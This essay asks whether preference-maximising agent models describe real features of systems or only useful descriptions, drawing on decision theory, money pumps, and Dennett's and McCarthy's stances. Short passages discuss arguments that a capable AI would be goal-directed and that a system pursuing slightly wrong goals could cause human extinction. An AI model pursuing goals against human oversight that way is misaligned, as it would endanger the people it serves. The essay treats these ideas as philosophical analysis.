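# Preference-maximising agents: whether they belong to the map or the territory, and when the model is useful

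## Maps, territories and models of agents

A preference-maximising agent ranks the outcomes it could bring about and, given its beliefs, picks the option it ranks highest. Economists build models of markets out of such agents, and philosophers use the idea to explain what it means to act rationally. Most people use a rough version of it every day to predict other people, though not to predict things like light switches. For example, someone who knows that a colleague hates crowds can predict that she will skip the office party without knowing anything about her brain.

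People disagree about what the prediction implies about the colleague. Perhaps she has a ranking of evenings inside her, and the person predicting her has discovered part of it. Or perhaps the ranking is a convenient summary of what she does, and belongs to the person summarising. The dispute is over whether "preference maximiser" names something a system is or only a way of describing it, and what makes the description worth using.

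In the common metaphor of map and territory, a map is any model or description that someone uses to predict or understand something. The territory is the thing itself, whose features don't depend on how anyone describes it. A preference-maximising model is a map that predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that the system picks the available option it ranks highest, given its beliefs.

The slogan "the map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War and became an independent philosopher of language. He used it in a 1931 lecture to the American Mathematical Society and again in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), an essay by a scholar of maps, transcribes both passages. Korzybski gave the example of three cities that lie from west to east in the order Paris,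 Dresden, Warsaw. A map that put Paris in the middle would lead travellers astray. A correct map, he wrote, has "a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness".

That clause later dropped out. S. I. Hayakawa, who popularised Korzybski's ideas, restated them in 1939 without the point about structure, and according to the essay it is Hayakawa's version that later writers have quoted under Korzybski's name. The loss matters here. The short slogan only warns against confusing two things, whereas Korzybski also offered an explanation of why some maps work and others don't. (The essay's author is not much impressed by the metaphor even in its full form, since Korzybski used "map" sometimes for a whole language and sometimes for a single statement.)

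People can easily confuse a map with the territory, and city transport maps are an everyday example. The London Underground diagram straightens winding lines and evens out the gaps between stations so that passengers can read it. *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?* reports that when residents of Greater London, Paris and Berlin were asked to sketch their own regions, their sketches matched the transport diagram, including its distortions, more closely than the geography. Some of them may have found the diagram easier to draw. Still, anyone who plans a walk across London from such a picture is treating the diagram's simplifications as facts about the city.

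The slogan was later taken up on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, where "map" mostly means a person's beliefs. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Skill: The Map is Not the Territory*, recommends picturing a belief in a thought bubble with reality outside it, and adds that only beliefs can be probabilistic, since reality is one way or another. The site's page on the *Mind projection fallacy*, the error of expecting the world to resemble too closely the way the mind represents it, gives the example of a coin that has been tossed and covered by a hand. The coin already lies heads or tails. If one person peeks and another doesn't, the first is certain, while the second should still say 50% about the same coin. The 50% therefore describes the second person's state of knowledge, and it is the right number for her to bet on until she looks.

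The coin example illustrates the problem with preferences better than the Underground example does. "She would rather be dry than unencumbered" may describe the person's actual state, as "the coin shows heads" describes the coin's, or it may be more like "the chance of heads is 50%", which is a sensible thing to say when predicting with limited information. We can't tell which from the slogan alone.

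### Preference, belief and expected utility

The vocabulary for such models comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. To prefer A to B, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the term, is to take A to be more desirable or more worthy of choice than B. Preference is therefore always a comparison. An agent's preferences form a ranking if they meet two conditions:

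- Completeness: for any two options, the agent holds at least one of them to be as good as the other. If each is as good as the other, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

Completeness and transitivity are both stronger assumptions than they seem. Many decision theorists think a sensible person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. Transitivity has a stronger defence, the money pump. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a small sum to swap C for A. She preferred each trade to keeping what she had, but she ends up with A again and less money.

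Whether completeness is a strong demand depends on what a preference is. Some economists hold that preferences are just choices, or dispositions to choose. On that reading, completeness holds almost automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have formed a judgement. The two groups can use the same formulas but mean different things by them.

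A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. The circular trader has none, since A's number would have to be lower than B's, B's lower than C's, and C's lower than A's. So far, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 serve as well as 1, 2 and 1,000. When decision theorists say that such preferences "can be represented as maximising utility", they mean that someone can write down numbers that fit the preferences. This doesn't imply that the agent contains or consults any numbers.

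Order is enough when the agent knows what each option will lead to. Usually it doesn't, and the model then needs beliefs, which decision theorists represent as probabilities between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the act × utility of the outcome]

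The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, then to stay dry carrying an umbrella, and least like to get wet.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
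| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

With these numbers, she takes the umbrella. Suppose the numbers are instead 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet, which leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. Under uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers therefore matter as well as their order.

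The gaps between the numbers represent how much risk the agent will accept. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring them with lotteries. On the first set of numbers, carrying the umbrella is halfway between the worst outcome (getting wet) and the best (staying dry without it), so the walker would be indifferent between carrying it and an even chance of the other two. On the second set, it is only a third of the way up, so a one-in-three chance of the best outcome would be enough to make her indifferent. She would therefore leave the umbrella at home once the chance of rain fell below a half on the first set, or below two thirds on the second. Anybody who watched her for a few weeks and knew the forecast could begin to tell which set described her, provided that she believed the forecast.

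Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when this kind of measurement is possible. The agent's ranking of lotteries must be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity requires that for any outcome between a worse and a better one, some gamble between the worse and better outcomes is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each in the same proportion with any third prospect leaves the mixture containing B at least as good as the one containing A. If and only if all four conditions hold, there is a utility function whose expected values reproduce the ranking. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature on different scales.

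Their lotteries had given probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. He showed that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy a longer list of conditions, they determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities, which he interpreted as the agent's beliefs. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

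Expected utility theory can be used as a normative theory of how people should choose or as a descriptive theory of how they do choose. Some economists require only that it predict choices correctly, whether or not it is accurate about the psychology that produces them. The dispute over map and territory concerns description and prediction. Whether anyone ought to maximise expected utility is a separate question, because a theory could be excellent advice even if it described people's behaviour poorly.

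### Three questions that run together

Arguments about whether something is "really" an agent tend to slide between three questions.

A system can be described as maximising preferences if there is a utility function, with beliefs where they are needed, that agrees with what the system does. The umbrella walker fits this description if she takes the umbrella whenever rain is likely enough and leaves it otherwise, even if she has never calculated with probabilities. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* states that rational choosers need only act as if they maximised expected utility, and need not have the concept.

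Describing something as a preference-maximising agent can fit its behaviour perfectly and still be a waste of effort, if the description predicts nothing that a simpler one would not. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a post on LessWrong, describes the procedure as assuming that an object is a rational agent with a certain preference, working out which action would satisfy that preference, and expecting that action. This is useful when a preference guessed from a few cases carries over to new ones. Someone who has learned how much a person minds getting wet can make a decent guess about whether that person will wait for the bus in a downpour or call a taxi. The usefulness of the description also depends on what its user already knows and what they would otherwise have to work out.

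Two observers might agree on every prediction about the walker, and agree that describing her in terms of preferences is the quickest way to reach those predictions, but still disagree about whether any fact makes the description true. One thinks they have found out what she wants, while the other thinks they have found a good shorthand.

Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others, though people often argue as if it did. "You could describe anything that way, so it is only a description" draws a conclusion about truth from a premise about fit, while "It works, so the preferences must be there" draws one from a premise about usefulness. Either inference might be sound, but each needs a reason. Korzybski's forgotten clause suggests a reason for the second. If a map is useful because its structure resembles the territory's, then a useful agent description must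 have something in common with the system. That common feature could be a ranking inside the walker that drives her choices, or just a regularity in the choices themselves.

There are four main answers to the question about truth.

- Preferences are only in the map: they belong to the model that an observer uses, and no further fact about the system makes the model true.
- They are in the territory as a mechanism: some state or process inside the system represents or ranks outcomes and helps to produce its choices.
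- They are in the territory as a pattern: the system's behaviour has a regularity that talk of preferences picks out, whatever machinery lies behind it, and the regularity (a "real pattern", in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase) is there whether or not anyone notices.
- They are relative to a frame: as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue about agency in general, the question has an answer only once someone has fixed a reference frame, meaning where the system's boundary lies, which variables describe it, which goals are candidates and what counts as adapting.

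## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising something

Whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises some utility function. This is true of people, rivers and machines that move at random, and the proof takes only a few lines. Shah (2018) gives a short version in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* and notes that others had published it before him.

Start with the system's rule of behaviour. A history is everything that has happened up to some moment, including the system's own earlier acts. The rule lists, for every possible history, what the system does next. Now give each act a number:

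U(history, act) = 1 if the rule prescribes that act after that history, and 0 if it doesn't

A system that follows its rule scores 1 at every step. Any departure scores 0 at the step where it happens, so only following the rule maximises the total score, U.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches its left arm twice, then its right arm once, and then starts again. Its utility function begins like this:

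| What has happened so far | Twitch left | Twitch right |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | 0 |
| left | 1 | 0 |
| left, left | 0 | 1 |
| left, left, right | 1 | 0 |

After four twitches the robot has 4 points, the most that anything could have. The construction needs a small repair if an act can destroy the system. If the rule sends the robot off a cliff at the second step, a robot that disobeyed once would lose a point and then live to collect many more. Scoring every step after the first departure at 0 removes that advantage. (Giving every act the number 0 from the start also works, since any behaviour at all maximises a constant.)

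Suppose someone has watched these four twitches and wants to predict the fifth. To fill in the next row of the table, she has to know what the robot will do. If she knows the rule, she can already predict the twitch, and the utilities add nothing. If she doesn't, she can put the 1 in either column, and both tables fit everything she has seen.

We can use the umbrella walker's first set of numbers to predict what she will do on a day with a 30% chance of rain, even if we have never seen her on such a day. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7 and taking it has 5, so we predict that she will leave it. That prediction could be wrong, but the robot's table can't be, because its author fills in each row to match what the robot does.

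### Apples, bananas and oranges

The money pump seems to be a counterexample, because circular preferences fit no utility function. Suppose a shopper prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and oranges to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent to swap for the fruit she prefers. A trader can swap her orange for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for an orange, and she loses three cents each time round.

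Yet four numbers fit her choices, if the apple counts as two outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| an apple when offered a banana | 4 |
| a banana | 3 |
| an orange | 2 |
| an apple when offered an orange | 1 |

She now picks the higher number in each of the three pairs, so her preferences no longer form a cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that the same move removes any cycle of preferences.

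The shopper is still three cents poorer under the redescription. It implies that being offered an orange moves the apple in her hand from the top of her preferences to the bottom, and that she then pays to get rid of it. That is a strange way to feel about an apple, but in other cases the finer description is clearly correct. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer is back where she started with less money, but she got the trip she paid for.

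A money pump shows a loss only if the person ends up with the same thing she started with, and somebody has to decide what counts as the same.

### How finely to divide outcomes

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells a well-known example that the economist Amartya Sen gave in 1993. A guest may choose one of two desserts, and the host will eat the other. Offered a big apple or an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Offered an orange or a small apple, he takes the orange. Offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices go in a circle, but nobody would call him confused. He cares about leaving the better apple for his host, and a list of outcomes that mentions only fruit leaves this out.

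The philosopher John Broome has a similar character called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, not cowardly. Splitting "home" into a cowardly and a blameless version makes his preferences consistent. Broome worried that nothing then prevents anyone from splitting any outcome on any pretext. If every cycle of preferences can be removed in this way, transitivity no longer forbids anything.

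Filipović illustrates where redescribing options might lead with an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer counts as a different option from buying Fiat when it isn't, Herb's preferences are as consistent as Maurice's.

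Broome's answer is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Staying at home is worse when it is cowardly, so Maurice may count doing so as a separate outcome. A Fiat share pays the same whatever Herb turned down to get it, so Herb, who cares only about returns, presumably may not make a similar distinction. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. They can't apply Broome's principle, because it requires judging single preferences. Broome concluded that they must either abandon their view or accept that rationality permits any pattern of choices.

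His principle is also hard to apply. Filipović gives Maurice a different reason. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly justifies the split. If it does, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat might justify his too, since both are unpleasant feelings about an option turned down.

Dreier, another philosopher, tried in 1996 to do without outside judgements by asking about a choice Maurice could never face. Would he prefer staying at home, with Rome as the rejected alternative, to mountaineering? If so, he does care what he is turning down. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette. She prefers the mountains to home and Rome to the mountains, but she prefers home to Rome, because in Rome she is homesick whenever she knows that she could have stayed. Her circular preferences seem as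 reasonable as Maurice's. Yet she may well prefer the mountains to home whatever the alternative was, and then she fails Dreier's test. Mamou thinks decision theory starts from a description containing everything the agent cares about and can't show whether that description is right. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that only some kinds of decision require transitivity.

All of these writers are asking what rationality requires. Someone who only wants to predict choices has an easier test: she can settle on a finer description, then check whether it predicts further choices correctly. "He leaves the better one for his host" also implies that Sen's guest will take the smaller slice of cake, and that he will eat the big apple when he is alone. "Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer" doesn't predict what Herb will do when someone offers him a Toyota. The guest's redescription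 can therefore be useful even without a general theory of which splits are rational.

### What gives the model content

A preference-maximising model can be wrong about a system only if its user restricts the model beforehand, most importantly by fixing the list of outcomes before looking at the choices. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, compares two ways of doing this. Outcomes could be states of the world at a moment or entire courses of events. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are momentary states, she has wasted $150, assuming she could have stayed in San Francisco for free. But if outcomes are courses of events, she may like round trips, and no set of choices could show that her preferences are inconsistent.

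Ngo also finds problems with defining preferences over momentary states, although this looks like the stricter option. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey. So if we take states literally, preferences over them rule out no more behaviour than preferences over courses of events do. They rule out some behaviour only when we group states by the features people care about, ignoring sunburn and the position of the sun. Preferences over momentary states also leave out some ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, but a snapshot of the world might not show whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost.

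Preferences also have to stay the same for a while. If the shopper's tastes may change between one trade and the next, her three purchases reveal three different rankings, each consistent. As Ngo notes, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and people do change what they want. Whether it is fair to assume stable preferences therefore depends on the agent and the period. The assumption is fair for somebody trading fruit for ten minutes, but poor for somebody growing up.

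Even with fixed outcomes and steady tastes, a utility function with enough numbers can fit almost any behaviour. If "getting wet" could have a different utility on each day of the year, the umbrella walker's three numbers would become a long list much like the robot's table, and we could not use her choices in March to predict her choices in April. A simple utility function uses the same few numbers every time, so the choices we have already observed limit which later choices would fit it. Economists who test whether real choices are consistent rely on restrictions of this kind, because without them every shopper would pass the test.

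### From maximising to having goals

Shah used the construction against an argument about advanced AI. Coherence arguments, such as the money pump, show that an agent whose choices break the rules of expected utility follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. A very capable system would presumably notice and correct such mistakes, so it should look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Some people inferred from this that it would pursue goals, and would be dangerous if its goals were even slightly wrong.

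Shah agrees that such a system would look like a maximiser but argues that this implies nothing about goals, because everything looks like a maximiser of something. The twitching robot does, and so does an agent that always takes the option whose name begins with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, and neither seems to want anything. He claims only that intelligence and coherence don't guarantee goals, not that people will avoid building systems that have them.

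Shah argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content even though any behaviour can be described as maximising something, because most of its conditions concern lotteries. An observer who watches a system follow one fixed course of events sees no lotteries, and can satisfy the remaining conditions by ranking that course of events above the alternatives. The theorem is useful to an agent that already has probabilities and a ranking of outcomes, because it shows how to combine them.

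In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses that a system people can usefully model as a maximiser, not merely force into the model, will seem goal-directed. Shah's argument allows for this, since it concerns systems about which we know only that some utility function fits.

Grace disagrees more deeply. She grants that a coherent agent could in principle twitch for ever, but she thinks the likelihood of a behaviour matters more in practice. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to be there, and the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the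 couple settle their argument.

Grace applies this to an imagined software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits this sequence of choices, but if the assistant actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, then its own preferences give it a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it too. Grace expects such corrections to produce a more consistent version of the original preferences. An agent that was vague about whether a red ball was worth ten blue balls or fifteen might settle on twelve, and would be unlikely to start valuing some exact sequence of trades.

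Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her reply also assumes that preferences belong to the territory, as something inside the system that can conflict while the behaviour stays the same. She acknowledges that people often define preferences by behaviour. On that definition, the two cars don't differ in their preferences until one of them moves. She also agrees that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it.

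### Utility functions as models of people

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, part of an earlier exchange on LessWrong, Sotala (2010) didn't deny that an "insanely complex" utility function could represent a person's preferences, but argued that other models are more useful and less misleading. He offered decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention moves between the possible results of each option, building up support until one option reaches a threshold. It predicts, for example, that people in a hurry will stick with the status quo more often, whereas a plain ranking of outcomes doesn't take into account how long a person thinks.

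A commenter called timtyler replied that the utility function needn't be complex. It can use any computable model of a person, assigning utility 1 at each moment to the action that the model produces and 0 to all the others. The utility-based model then chooses the action with the highest utility, and it need only be slightly more complex than the simplest model that works. Another commenter objected that this "enables no predictions" and "is not a model at all", because anyone using it must know the action before assigning the utility.

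On complexity, timtyler is right. His wrapper adds only a line or two to whatever it wraps, so Sotala's "insanely complex" is wrong unless the best model of a person is itself insanely complex (which it may be). The objector goes slightly too far, since a wrapped model does make predictions, but they all come from the model inside. A utility function wrapped around decision field theory would predict exactly what decision field theory predicts, so the wrapper's simplicity is no reason to prefer utility functions to Sotala's alternative. When Sotala asked for a case where the wrapping helped, timtyler answered that a common format lets people compare very different agents, such as a human and a machine. That would be a real benefit if the utilities described what each agent was trying to achieve, but they are only ones and zeros recording what it did.

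One commenter defended the model differently, by pointing to microeconomics. There, a much simpler utility function, together with the assumption that people maximise it reasonably well, predicts that demand falls when prices rise and that price ceilings cause shortages. Others in the thread thought such predictions trivial or the assumptions plainly false. Sotala conceded that the model is sometimes useful, provided that its users remember it is a simplification. The microeconomic model uses a short list of outcomes and a few stable numbers rather than the universal construction, and people's behaviour could prove it wrong.

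## The light switch and the person: when an agent description helps

In *Time for Action* (1989) and again in *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham described a light switch as a very cooperative agent. On this view, the switch can pass current whenever it likes, and it does so whenever, and only when, it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it.

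The story is coherent, and it correctly predicts that the light will come on when somebody flicks the switch. But it "does not buy us anything", as Shoham put it, because we understand the mechanism well enough to say more simply that flicking the switch closes a gap in a circuit.

Taking the story seriously would also lead to false predictions. A cooperative agent ought to respond when we shout "Lights!" and ignore an elbow that knocks the switch by accident. To avoid these errors, we would have to add that the switch understands only flicks and takes every flick for a request. The amended story would add nothing to the plain rule that the light comes on when something moves the switch. That rule is a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal. An agent description explains behaviour by goals or preferences, usually together with beliefs.

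Shoham thought that people, robots and perhaps operating systems were different, since we know much less about how they work. He also noticed that we tend to drop agent descriptions as we learn more. According to the psychologist Jean Piaget, children of about four to six say that clouds move because they follow us around, and older children stop believing this. If we describe people as agents only because we don't understand their brains, neuroscience might one day lead us to stop describing them in terms of what they want.

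### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

Shoham was building on a distinction from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it.

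McCarthy's test case was a thermostat, which he chose partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to ascribe beliefs to machines. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about other subjects, such as the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. He considered these ascriptions legitimate, but admitted that people can understand thermostats without them.

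He did see a modest benefit. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs fit all of them. But the plain rule about when the heat goes on and off fits them all too. These differences are a reason to ignore the springs and wires, and we can do that without mentioning beliefs.

McCarthy found a better example in the time-sharing systems of the 1970s, large programs that divided one computer among many users. Suppose such a system won't run somebody's program. It may believe that he doesn't want to run it, that he has only just run it, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs something unavailable. A technician can often test these guesses while knowing little about the system's inner workings, which other people may have written years before. Even the system's complete code may not help much, because its current state can be hard to observe and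 a simulation might run a billion times too slowly.

Shoham worried that people would call one part of a machine a "belief" and another a "commitment" for no good reason. If they could swap the labels, or use "F112" and "F358" instead, the words would add nothing. He therefore set three conditions for ascribing a mental quality to part of a machine:

- There is a precise theory of that quality, which roughly matches the ordinary use of the word.
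- Someone has shown that the part obeys the theory.
- Someone has shown that the theory does real work in analysing or designing the machine.

His example was a network of processors that send each other messages. Engineers naturally say things like "A doesn't know yet that the network is back up, and B knows that A doesn't know, so B won't send the next message." Researchers made this precise by saying that a processor knows something if it is true in every state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own state. They showed that knowledge in this sense obeys a standard logic, and used that logic to prove facts about the network's behaviour. They could in principle have replaced every "knows" with a statement about states, but the result would have been too complicated to follow.

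The standard logic matched ordinary knowledge imperfectly, because it assumes that anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. This caused no problems with simple messages, but Shoham pointed out that it makes the logic useless for studying codes, where an eavesdropper may have enough information to determine the answer but need far too long to work it out. A mental term can therefore be justified for one purpose and misleading for another. Someone could probably devise a precise theory of cooperation that the light switch would satisfy, but the theory would not be useful.

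### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing against a chess computer could use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, she would work out the move from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but it involves far too many variables for anyone to manage. The physical stance works better in a kitchen, where the cook can predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. It is also the only stance from which anyone can normally predict a breakdown, such as the computer failing to reply because it isn't plugged in.

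From the design stance, she would ignore the physical details and assume that the machine works as its designers intended. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions by hand. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, by looking at where the alarm is set, without caring whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or, in an example from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), if someone has pumped it full of liquid helium. The design stance may still involve an agent, since "this switch is for the ceiling light" can be a remark about what an electrician had in mind, but it doesn't treat the switch itself as an agent.

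From the intentional stance, she would treat the computer as a rational agent. She would work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then expect it to do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett's rule of thumb for beliefs is that an agent believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put it in a position to learn. If someone watched a gun being loaded, for example, we would doubt his claim that he didn't know it was loaded. The preference-maximising model is a stricter version of this stance that replaces a loose list of desires with a complete ranking.

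The intentional stance requires no knowledge of physics or programming, but it is riskier because the player has to assume both that the computer is working properly and that it is well designed. If the programmers left a weakness in it, she will expect a strong move and see a poor one. She must also find the best move herself, and may fail if the computer plays better than she does.

A chess player can change stances toward a chess computer as her purposes change. Dennett suggested the intentional stance for playing against the computer, the design stance for redesigning it and the physical stance for repairing it. He expected the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think that something is well designed and doubt that we could predict it in either of the other ways. We have reason to think this of chess computers because their programmers are skilled, and of animals because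 natural selection shaped them. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go, even if we have never read about an experiment on mice. Light switches are also well designed, but they are so easy to predict that we don't need the intentional stance.

### Five tests

These arguments appeal to several different advantages of an agent description, and not everything that has one of them has the rest.

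| | Stone | Light switch | Thermostat | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism unknown, or too costly to compute? | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Is the agent description shorter than a list of responses? | No | No | Hardly | Yes | Usually |
| Does the system reach the same end by other routes when something interferes? | No | No | It has only one route | Yes, on the board | Often |
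| Do predictions carry over to new situations? | Trivially | No | A little | Within chess | Widely |
| Are the errors tolerable? | There are none | After amendments | For heating, less so for repairs | For playing, less so for debugging | For many purposes |

The stone can be described as an agent in the same empty way as the twitching robot. Dennett's example was the lectern he was speaking from, which stays put as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there.

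Someone may fully understand a mechanism and still be unable to compute its behaviour fast enough to predict it. McCarthy imagined robots living in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Large patterns of cells can work as computers, so they could serve as the robots' brains. Even if the robots knew the rule and the complete starting state of their world, a simulation from the beginning would always run more slowly than the world itself, so it would never catch up with the present. McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would have to predict the others by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove this.

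A list of responses has two lines for the light switch and three for the thermostat. McCarthy's description of the thermostat, which gives it three beliefs and a goal, is no shorter. Nobody could list a chess program's reply to every possible position, but "it tries to checkmate its opponent" and the rules of chess fit on a page or two. Comparing the agent description only with the list overstates its advantage, because the program's text is also far shorter than the list and predicts every move exactly. Formal measures of agency are meant to make the comparison fairer by using good descriptions of both kinds, agent and non-agent.

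The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), put most weight on the variety of ways an animal reaches the same end. He described an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention a desire for food. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These situations may have nothing in common except that in each of them, or in others that seem much like it to the animal, the animal could do something to get food. Its movements may have nothing in common except that they are the kind that would get it food.

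Here, "it wants food and does what it thinks will get some" groups together events that would otherwise seem unrelated. It also supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow." Bennett thought an agent description is legitimate only if it groups events in this way, which he called the unity condition. A chemist could perhaps explain each of the animal's movements more deeply, but Bennett could not believe that physiology would reveal what they share. If he is right, the agent description will stay useful however much we learn about the mechanism. That would answer the worry about the clouds, because we can see what their movements have in common without saying "they follow us around."

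Thermostats don't meet Bennett's condition, and a fault in McCarthy's own heating illustrates why. The upstairs of his house was too hot because a controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but a valve was stuck. The agent description was some help with the diagnosis, since it suggested two sensible things to check: whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, and whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did. The system was physically capable of getting round the problem by shutting down until the whole house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. It didn't do so, and the household did it by hand. Only the people kept pursuing a comfortable temperature when the usual way of reaching it failed.

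Dennett pointed out that the same thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody connected it to different equipment, so its inner states are not specifically about warmth. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms. Assuming that it wants the room warm also lets us predict new things, for example that it will find another supplier if its dealer closes. Dennett saw no particular point at which such a device begins to have real beliefs. Bennett agreed that it is a matter of degree, but thought that a simple thermostat is too simple to have any beliefs.

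It is hard to know in advance how well predictions will carry over to new situations. A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, a LessWrong post about Dennett's idea, raises this problem for arguments that an AI system will pursue its goals to the point of human extinction. The intentional stance may have predicted the system well in every situation anyone has observed, but none of those situations involved human extinction. The commenter would want other evidence, such as details of the mechanism. The objection is fair, and it applies to people too, since someone's choices among restaurants may be a poor guide to what she would do in a shipwreck.

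Whether errors are tolerable depends on how precise the prediction has to be. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but according to Dennett perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Narrowing the options this far helps an opponent prepare, but it isn't enough to bet on a particular move. We can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but we may be confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today. Sometimes even loose predictions fail. Dennett mentions an asylum attendant who handles an obsessively contrary patient by exploiting the pattern in the patient's responses, which is closer to operating a device than to dealing with a person.

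### Where the tests disagree

Many people flick the light switch when they walk into a dark room during a power cut, although they know that there is no power. If we describe such a person as an agent who wants light and believes that the switch is dead, we would expect her to go straight for a torch. A device description of her, "she flicks the switch when she enters a dark room", gives the better prediction. The agent description works again a moment later, when she goes to find the torch.

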